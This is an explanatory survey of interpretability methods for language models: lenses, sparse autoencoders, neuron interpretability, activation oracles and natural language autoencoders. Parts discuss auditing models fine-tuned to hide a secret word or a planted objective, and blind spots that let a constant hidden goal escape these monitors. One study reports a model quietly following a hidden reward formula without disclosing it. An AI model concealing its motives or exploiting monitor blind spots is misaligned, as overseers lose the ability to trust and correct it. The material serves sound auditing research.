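Averaging over many prompts separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. As a hypothetical example, take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Suppose that a push in some direction raises the score of "8" by 5 and the score of "spider" by 1. In 999 other prompts, the same push raises "spider" by 1 but has no effect on "8". The average effect is 1 on "spider" and only 0.005 on "8", so the lens labels the direction "spider". The average also includes effects at later positions, so a word can rank highly even if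 the model is not about to output it.

The readout is an approximation. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens applies it to the whole activation. Averaging over prompts will also miss any effect that only a few contexts produce.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers for the prompt about legs, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the list at successively later layers. The lens also gives "fake" and "fictional" when a model reads a staged test scenario.

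### Swapping one concept for another

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a *lens vector*, the direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. To swap two concepts, the researchers find the combination of their two lens vectors that best fits the activation, exchange the two coefficients and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the vectors for "spider" and "ant" were the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, the activation (5, 1, 2) would become (1, 5, 2). Swapping them at every position of the prompt about legs changed the model's answer from "8" to "6".

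On 50 factual prompts that each required one unspoken step, swapping in a new concept made the matching answer rank first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Lens vectors are chosen for their effect on later words, so changing them changes what the model says partly by design. The result with "6" is less circular, because the vector for "ant" was chosen for its effect on the word "ant" rather than on "6".

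The vector for "spider" might still contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would have edited the answer directly. The researchers tested this by swapping the answers at different depths. Swaps of the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model apparently used the concept before it computed the answer.

The researchers also built a representation of each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part made of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. The remainder therefore acted mostly by restoring the concept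 to the lens directions in later layers.

The swaps are less reliable across a wider range of tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Across all 192 trials, which also covered months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers without these directions, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the lens vectors for the number words.

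### Words in the readout that the model does not use

Two further experiments compare what the lens shows with what the model uses. The model read eight passages whose language was obvious but never named in one experiment, and eleven passages with lines of a fixed width in the other. The researchers changed the language or the line length in lens coordinates and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Property in the readout? | Did the swap change the result? |
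|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text with correct line breaks | No | No |

When the model continued a Spanish passage, the lens decoded "Spanish", but changing that representation to "French" didn't change the language of the text. When the model broke lines at the right width, it must have used some measure of length, but no number appeared in the readout. So neither the presence nor the absence of a word in the readout proves whether the model is using that concept for its current task.

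### Suppressing the lens directions

The researchers then suppressed the most active lens vectors regardless of what they stood for. At every position in a band of layers, they found the ten most active vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They did not suppress the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would affect internal reasoning and not simply block the output. They used three strengths of suppression, which differed in how many layers they covered.

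Heavy suppression reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from nearly perfect to almost zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The suppressed model also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. But it did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, judging grammar, extracting answers from a passage, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps.

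Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve these directions, but the evidence is mixed. Suppressing the directions left scores on the multiple-choice MMLU largely intact, but scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the smaller model. Under suppression, the model seems often able to recognise a correct answer, which requires retrieving something from its weights. Suppression does more harm to its ability to produce an answer without options, perhaps because many trivia questions identify their subject only through a description.

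For the study of memory, the MMLU result is the more important one. A model can draw on stored knowledge without needing the most prominent words in its lens readout, so an analyst who watches only the readout will miss much of the retrieval, though how much is unclear. The procedure removed ten lens directions at a time, while typically about 25 were active, although the summary describes it as deleting the whole set. It also left in place the directions for words the model was about to say, which in a test of recall often include the answer. An experimenter cannot delete all the lens directions and keep the rest of the state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and together the lens vectors may span the entire space.

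The researchers can measure how much of an activation's variance a few lens vectors account for, and it was never more than 10%. They compare this small, widely used part to the "global workspace" that one neuroscience theory proposes to explain conscious access in the brain. They claim the two are similar in function, not architecture, since a transformer has no clearly separate input processors and no recurrent loops within a single pass.

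### What the Jacobian lens misses

The basic version of the lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to name has no entry of its own. The lens also gives noisy and mostly unreadable lists in roughly the first third of the network. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they contain something it could and the lens fails to recover it.

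In an experiment that did not rely on the lens, the researchers blended the starting vectors of two country names and measured which country each layer's activation was closer to. In early layers, the activation followed the blend smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. Readable lens content also begins at about this depth, so something in the network does change there, but this does not establish that the earlier layers are empty.

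The readout is also a poor record of what the model has read. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared in the top 25 entries of at least one examined layer, and a single layer usually showed just one or two. The earlier words still had their own entries in the KV cache, where attention could reach them. When the words came from one category, almost all 80 appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. After "shark" alone, the readout contained "whale" and "submarine".

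### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not depend on the vocabulary. It learns its own dictionary from a large collection of saved activations. An encoder turns each activation h into a long list of strengths f, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the corresponding number in f says how strongly it is active. Training minimises

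‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that increases the loss for every active feature. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, since otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making f tiny and the columns huge. Many later SAEs enforce sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only a fixed number of features active.

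Suppose a network has one direction for animals, (1, 0), and another for whatever is specific to dogs, (0, 1). A text about cats gives the activation (3, 0), and a text about dogs gives (3, 4). A dictionary with these two directions rebuilds both activations perfectly, using strengths of 3 and 4 for the dog text, which gives a penalty of 7λ. If (0.6, 0.8) replaces the dog direction, the dog text's activation is 5 times this vector, so the SAE can rebuild it with a single feature and a penalty of 5λ. Nothing changes for the cat text. The second dictionary therefore has a lower loss, and training pushes the SAE toward it. For an activation (h₁, h₂), an encoder can compute the required strengths with ReLU(h₁ − 0.75h₂) for the animal feature and ReLU(1.25h₂) for the dog feature.

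In the second dictionary, the animal feature is active for cats and inactive for dogs. Someone who inspected a few texts about cats would label it "animal" and later conclude that a text about dogs had nothing to do with animals. This failure is called *feature absorption*, because the specific feature absorbs part of the general one. The SAE's loss rewards this result, since it does not measure whether features match the concepts a person would choose. A linear probe trained on labelled texts could avoid the problem by using the direction (1, 0), which gives 3 for both animals.

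### Why enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders faded

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Later work on Claude 3 Sonnet scaled the method to millions of features. At the time, SAEs looked like a general answer to superposition because they seemed able to separate overlapping features without anyone naming them first.

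The results of 2024 and 2025 were less encouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's overview of the field, describes three disappointments. Different teams that mapped the same model obtained different features. Features with clear labels turned out to be vague. For example, one labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text or to text with no apparent connection. And SAEs generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay from Stanford, also notes that SAEs performed worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models with them.

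Disagreement between dictionaries is a serious problem for anyone who wants an inventory of what a model stores. If two SAEs reconstruct the same activations equally well from different features, good reconstruction cannot show which features the model uses. The result depends on the number of features, the value of λ and the text used to train the SAE, all of which the researcher chooses.

Good summary scores are also weak evidence that an SAE has found learned features. An SAE may find orderly features even in a network with random weights, because such a network can preserve much of the structure of its input text. SAE results therefore need to be compared with results from an untrained network, as the Othello-GPT probes were. Some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but the usual aggregate scores often fail to identify them.

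Comparing SAEs with probes on detection benchmarks is somewhat unfair to SAEs, though, because such benchmarks specify the concept in advance and often supply labelled examples, which suits probes. SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. They may suggest a hypothesis that a researcher can then test with a probe or an intervention, and the dictionary doesn't have to be complete or unique for that purpose.

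The Jacobian lens study offers some support for this more modest use. Only a small fraction of SAE features pointed in directions that the lens could express, and the others mostly concerned syntax and low-level bookkeeping. SAEs can therefore describe parts of an activation that the lens cannot. In some middle layers, the features that best matched the lens also affected the next feed-forward layer more than the lens vectors did. The researchers suggest that these features may be closer to the model's real units than vectors tied to single tokens.

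### The dispute over single neurons

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron here is one key-value pair of a feed-forward layer. Its value is a fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream at varying strength. A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and superposition became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to more than one feature, from superposition, in which feature directions overlap. A network with two neurons and two features could place the features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not be in superposition because their directions are perpendicular.

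On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the standard explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that early researchers had misread their best-known examples. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now considers it a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata had helped develop both the older view and the tools that seemed to confirm it.

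His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and grows related branches during training. One neuron in a language model responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last patterns look unrelated without the intermediate step. He attributes much of the remaining confusion in InceptionV1 to its architecture. He finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret in a model with the same size and training data but later improvements to the design.

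Neurons in language models such as Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and each of these two sides is called a pole. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata's estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These are percentages of poles, so if the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of whole neurons would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs could differ.

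The figure also does not show that the readable share rose from 1.7% to 90%. Mowshowitz rejects that comparison as not like for like. The 1.7% comes from Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he re-examined a random sample of 500 of them with modern AI tools and found that about 70% had one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, but the definition of "one meaning" is a greater source of uncertainty.

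Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the linear Othello study, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he considers its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. The objection is hard to dismiss, because a person who tries hard enough can find a common theme in almost any collection of texts. A fair test would measure how well a description predicts the neuron's responses to new text, and whether descriptions of random directions, produced with the same effort, predict those directions' responses just as well.

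In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) take up this challenge and conclude that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Their tests include using a description to detect when a neuron fires, simulate its activations and write new inputs that activate it, and they also examine random directions as a baseline. They allow that a neuron can have more than one meaning, describing one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so replication by another group would carry more weight.

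Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features. This weakens the argument for training a separate dictionary before tracing a computation, although even a few active neurons may be hard to interpret.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write as well as what activates them, using the Jacobian lens to read their output vectors. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix software with scripture, but it contributes the same name in both cases. An automated description of its inputs had missed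 this shared output completely. Whether such a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether one examines its inputs or its output, which probably explains part of the dispute. The method can only sort contributions that the lens can express in words.

*NeuronScope* (2026) divides the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups and gives a separate explanation for each. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) links concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation. Changing the neuron only within the relevant range did substantially less damage to other concepts than switching it off. If concepts occupy different ranges, a label based on the strongest activations may be correct but omit the neuron's other uses.

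Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Hindustan Times reports that he worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might have a quite different role when it fires together with another one. An inventory of neurons could help researchers form hypotheses, but it would not rule out that a particular combination of neurons stores something else.

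Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested how far single neurons can replace tools that need labels. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, then used them to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally outperformed keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

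## Can a second language model describe in words what a state holds?

An *activation verbalizer* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. It can express ideas that have no single word, whereas a lens returns only single words and a sparse autoencoder returns directions that someone still has to label. However, its sentences can be fluent and false. Activation oracles answer a researcher's question about an activation, while natural language autoencoders describe the activation without a question.

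### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on earlier models that answered narrow sets of questions about activations. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target model. A researcher runs the target model on some text and saves the residual stream at several positions in one layer. Without giving the oracle the text, she then prompts it with the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

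At each placeholder, an early layer of the oracle has its own activation h. The researchers add the saved activation v to it, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. The saved activation v = (0, 20) is rescaled to that length, giving (0, 5), and added to h, so the result is (3, 9). But v = (0, 2) gives the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation without its length. In the one-number onion code described earlier, this would erase every symbol after the first, because only the sign would remain. A vector with thousands of entries loses much less, since the relative sizes of its entries stay the same.

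Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks:

- answering questions about a conversation's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before it
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, for example about its sentiment or whether a statement is true
- predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the saved positions, which needs no labels

This took only 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

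### Facts and secrets the oracle was not trained on

The training activations all came from the original target models. The most informative tests used copies of those models that had learned something new through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Neither the oracle's weights nor the prompt contained this new information, so the oracle could only get it from the activations or guess.

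Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. Each copy had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best other interpretability tool. In another test, a larger model followed instructions hidden in an encoded string, and the oracle identified the instructions in 59% of cases, compared with 52%.

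A third test, PersonaQA, used invented biographies of 100 people. The target model learned, for example, that Maria Silva's favourite food was pizza. The researchers then gave the target model only the prompt "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle what her favourite food was. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly, but oracle training made no clear difference for that model.

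The fine-tuned models had stored more than these low scores suggest, since they answered over 80% of open questions about the biographies when asked directly. But an oracle reads activations, and a prompt that contains only a name may not lead the model to retrieve the person's favourite food from its weights. Linear probes also reached only 25% on a related dataset. An oracle's wrong answer could therefore mean either that it misread the activation or that the activation did not contain the fact.

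### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and a researcher has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both requirements. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models made from copies of the target model:

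1. The *verbalizer* turns an activation h into a text z. The activation takes the place of one token's starting vector in a fixed prompt, and the verbalizer writes a few short passages about it.
2. The *reconstructor* turns z back into an estimate ĥ of the activation. It has only the target model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an added constant converts its last activation into ĥ.

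Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² between the state h and its reconstruction ĥ. If the reconstructor can rebuild h from the text alone, the text must contain much of the information in h.

A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense about a middle-layer activation because it has never received one as input. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need in order to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

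In the main phase, the verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation h, and the reconstructor's error determines their reward. Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8), and two descriptions lead to the estimates (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.8, so training makes the first kind of description more likely. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because the error cannot pass back through a choice of words as it does through ordinary layers. The reconstructor learns at the same time by regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

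The reward does not measure whether a description is true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final descriptions for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

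### What reconstruction leaves out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always outputs the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions miss 20 to 40% of the variance.

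That remainder may still be important. In the Jacobian lens experiments, a part with only 10 to 15% of the variance in a concept's representation often determined the answer. The score is also an average over a large body of ordinary text. If some content appears in one activation in 10,000, and those activations vary about as much as the rest, completely failing to reconstruct them lowers the score by only about 0.0001. A method can therefore score high and still miss a rare piece of stored information entirely.

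Each NLA also reads only one layer. In a test model with planted content, descriptions from an NLA reading a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the theme of its hidden objective, but descriptions from NLAs reading layers two-thirds of the way through did not. Describing every token at every layer would take a lot of computation, since each activation's description is about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, even at one layer.

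### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

The clearest demonstration of an NLA uses a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model writes the second line, the NLA's description mentions a rabbit several times. This suggests that the model has planned the rhyme.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting the original reconstruction from the edited one gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break:

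h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. Using the difference cancels any error that both reconstructions share. If the reconstructions are (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.3), then Δ = (−0.4, 0.4, 0), and a shared mistake in the third number has no effect.

At a strength of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The edit to Opus 4.6 may therefore have been at the wrong layer, or the plan may have been spread over several tokens.

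The experiment shows that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme and that the description identified a relevant direction. It does not confirm the rest of the description, which quoted lines that were not in the prompt.

### Unexpected replies in Russian

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

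Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five such conversations, each with a reply in a different unexpected language. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to treat the user as a native speaker of the reply's language on very little evidence.

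This led the researchers to suspect faulty fine-tuning data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect slight signs of a user's native language and answer in it. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data. This strongly supports the NLA's usefulness, because its descriptions led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without relying on the NLA. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stricter test of the cause.

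### Confabulation

A *confabulation* is a fluent but false statement in an activation verbalizer's output about the activation or its input. Claims about the input are easiest to check because the researcher has the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract individual claims, judge whether each was true and rate how specific it was.

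False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Most were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Two signs indicated that a claim was more likely to be true:

- **Breadth:** claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details.
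- **Repetition:** a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of some of the nine tokens before it.

Both signs have limits. Broad claims are more often true partly because they rule out less. For example, "a historical text" fits far more passages than the name of a chronicle. Neighbouring activations share most of their context and pass through the same verbalizer, which may repeat its usual mistakes across them too. Ten similar descriptions of neighbouring activations are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

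A third check uses the reconstructor. If a claim carries information about the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims reliably.

All these measurements concern claims about the input text. An analyst usually wants to know about the model's plans, assumptions or stored knowledge, which often can't be checked against any text. The error rate for claims about these could be quite different.

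Oracles confabulate too, and being asked a question may make this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained some of their verbalizers to answer questions, and simply rewording the questions changed the scores by as much as 10% in either direction. One of these oracles, when asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian can guess a plausible answer from the question, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted has no such hint.

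### Does the answer come from the activation?

An activation can contain enough information to reconstruct much of the preceding text. A verbalizer could recover that text, add its own general knowledge and answer as any reader would. If it describes an activation as about "the capital of France", the activation may contain only "Paris", and the fact that Paris is the capital may come from the verbalizer's weights.

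*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave a language model only the input text, without any activations. This baseline matched or outperformed the verbalizers on feature-extraction datasets, so those datasets cannot show whether a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a model with access to the full input would probably score highly on their own evaluations.

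The secret-word tests are good evidence against this objection, because the secret is in neither the text nor the oracle's weights. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also address it in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtract the original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned copy, which should cancel much of what both models encode about the text, and have an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of their test models.

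*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changes the training questions. It argues that many of the older questions may have taught oracles to guess, because the answers were hard to recover from the activations. In the new method, a language model splits the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on it.

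It also matters which model the verbalizer starts from. In the audit of the test model with a hidden objective, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the NLA from a copy of that model. The NLA sometimes named an invented study that the test model had learned about in training, although the NLA's own training data never mentioned it. But the NLA's starting weights already contained the study, so its naming the study is good evidence that the study was stored somewhere in the test model's weights, but weaker evidence that it was in the activation being examined.

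### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description can be accurate enough to pick out an activation and still omit what an analyst needs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar pair of models. The models' descriptions were enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Yet linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations. For example, a description that mentions an unusual name may be enough to distinguish a text from 999 others without revealing whether the text's author is angry.

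Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, turn this into a general objection. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation, the second could be false or missing without changing the score. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to find the activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does.

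Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual, but the confabulation results are consistent with it. Deleting a false claim harmed reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text, as one would expect if wording scores well for bringing the reconstructor close to the right activation, whether or not it is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions reconstruction as a test of faithfulness. It compares scores from the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to scores from an independent reconstructor, which could not have adapted to that verbalizer's wording.

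Steering is a stronger test because it checks what the model does. In a second experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of one token and added the resulting direction to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. Unlike the change from "rabbit" to "mouse", this edit did not contain the desired answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

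Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affected the choice, but argue that it need not be a "belief" about the reward and could instead represent the instructions. This distinction matters less for the study of memory than the causal result, because on either reading the activation carried information about the reward and the model used it. They propose making such tests routine. Researchers would edit one claim in a description and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

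### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle read a fine-tuned model worse after training on that model's own activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words without saying it, then trained a separate oracle on each copy.

| Oracle | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 94% |
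| Trained on a copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| Trained on a copy with the same secret word | 35% |

These results are for cooperative test models trained only on the word game. With models trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller. The blind spot depended on which word the oracle was trained on. When a test model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

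The oracle had received the information about the secret word but had learned not to use it in its answer. A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word far better than chance. The probability of the right word also partly recovered when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23.

A likely explanation, which the experiment did not test directly, is that the secret left a similar trace in all the training activations. A signal that is always present does not help the oracle tell training answers apart, so the oracle can learn to ignore it. NLAs might have a similar weakness. The reconstructor can store anything common to all activations in its added constant, so the verbalizer gains no reward for mentioning it. A goal active in every context would be this kind of signal.

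The study covers one model and five words, so it does not show how common such blind spots are. Still, it supports including an oracle trained on the original model as a precaution when examining a fine-tuned one.

### How much confidence an answer deserves

Oracles usually give an answer even when the activation provides little basis for one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether a confidence score could separate right answers from wrong ones, using four oracles and 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method.

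The simplest method was to prompt the oracle for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Another was to sample answers to the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and measure how often the most common answer appeared. A third, called forced choice, calculated the probability of each of the 20 possible words. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 means the score doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

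| Oracle for | Stated number | Agreement over 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence number that each oracle stated was no help in judging whether its answer was right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were right, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement between repeated answers was much more informative. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also relies on agreement, discarding answers that do not recur often enough.

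Answers that 80% of samples agree on are not necessarily right 80% of the time, so agreement is not automatically a *calibrated* probability. How often answers agree depends on how random the sampling is, and the best setting differed between oracles. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting.

Forced choice also improved accuracy, which rose from 22 to 59% for the Gemma-2-9B oracle. Most wrong free-text answers had been generic replies, such as "secret" or "password", that named none of the 20 words. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice found the right word. A vague or wrong sentence from an oracle is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks the information.

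Forced choice requires a list that contains the right answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list. She can still use agreement to decide which answers to investigate first. She would also need to examine several layers. When Torrielli and colleagues compared depths for Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, but 6% with activations from halfway.

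## Where are facts kept in the weights, and can they be located?

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must store the tower's location somewhere in its weights, because the prompt does not contain it. Lenses, sparse autoencoders and activation verbalizers describe activations, so they can show that a model has recalled a fact but not which weights supplied it. To find those weights, researchers trace a single fact through the network, then check their findings by trying to rewrite the fact.

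### From the prompt to the answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed the best-known account of this process. The model receives "Space Needle" as several tokens, ending in "le". At that position, feed-forward layers in the middle of the network respond to the name and add properties of the tower to the residual stream. Attention layers nearer the output then copy this information to the last position, "of", where the model predicts the next word. Jia and colleagues describe 2023 experiments that blocked one kind of layer at a time and showed a similar sequence, in which early feed-forward layers added most of the information to the subject's representation and later attention layers extracted the requested property.

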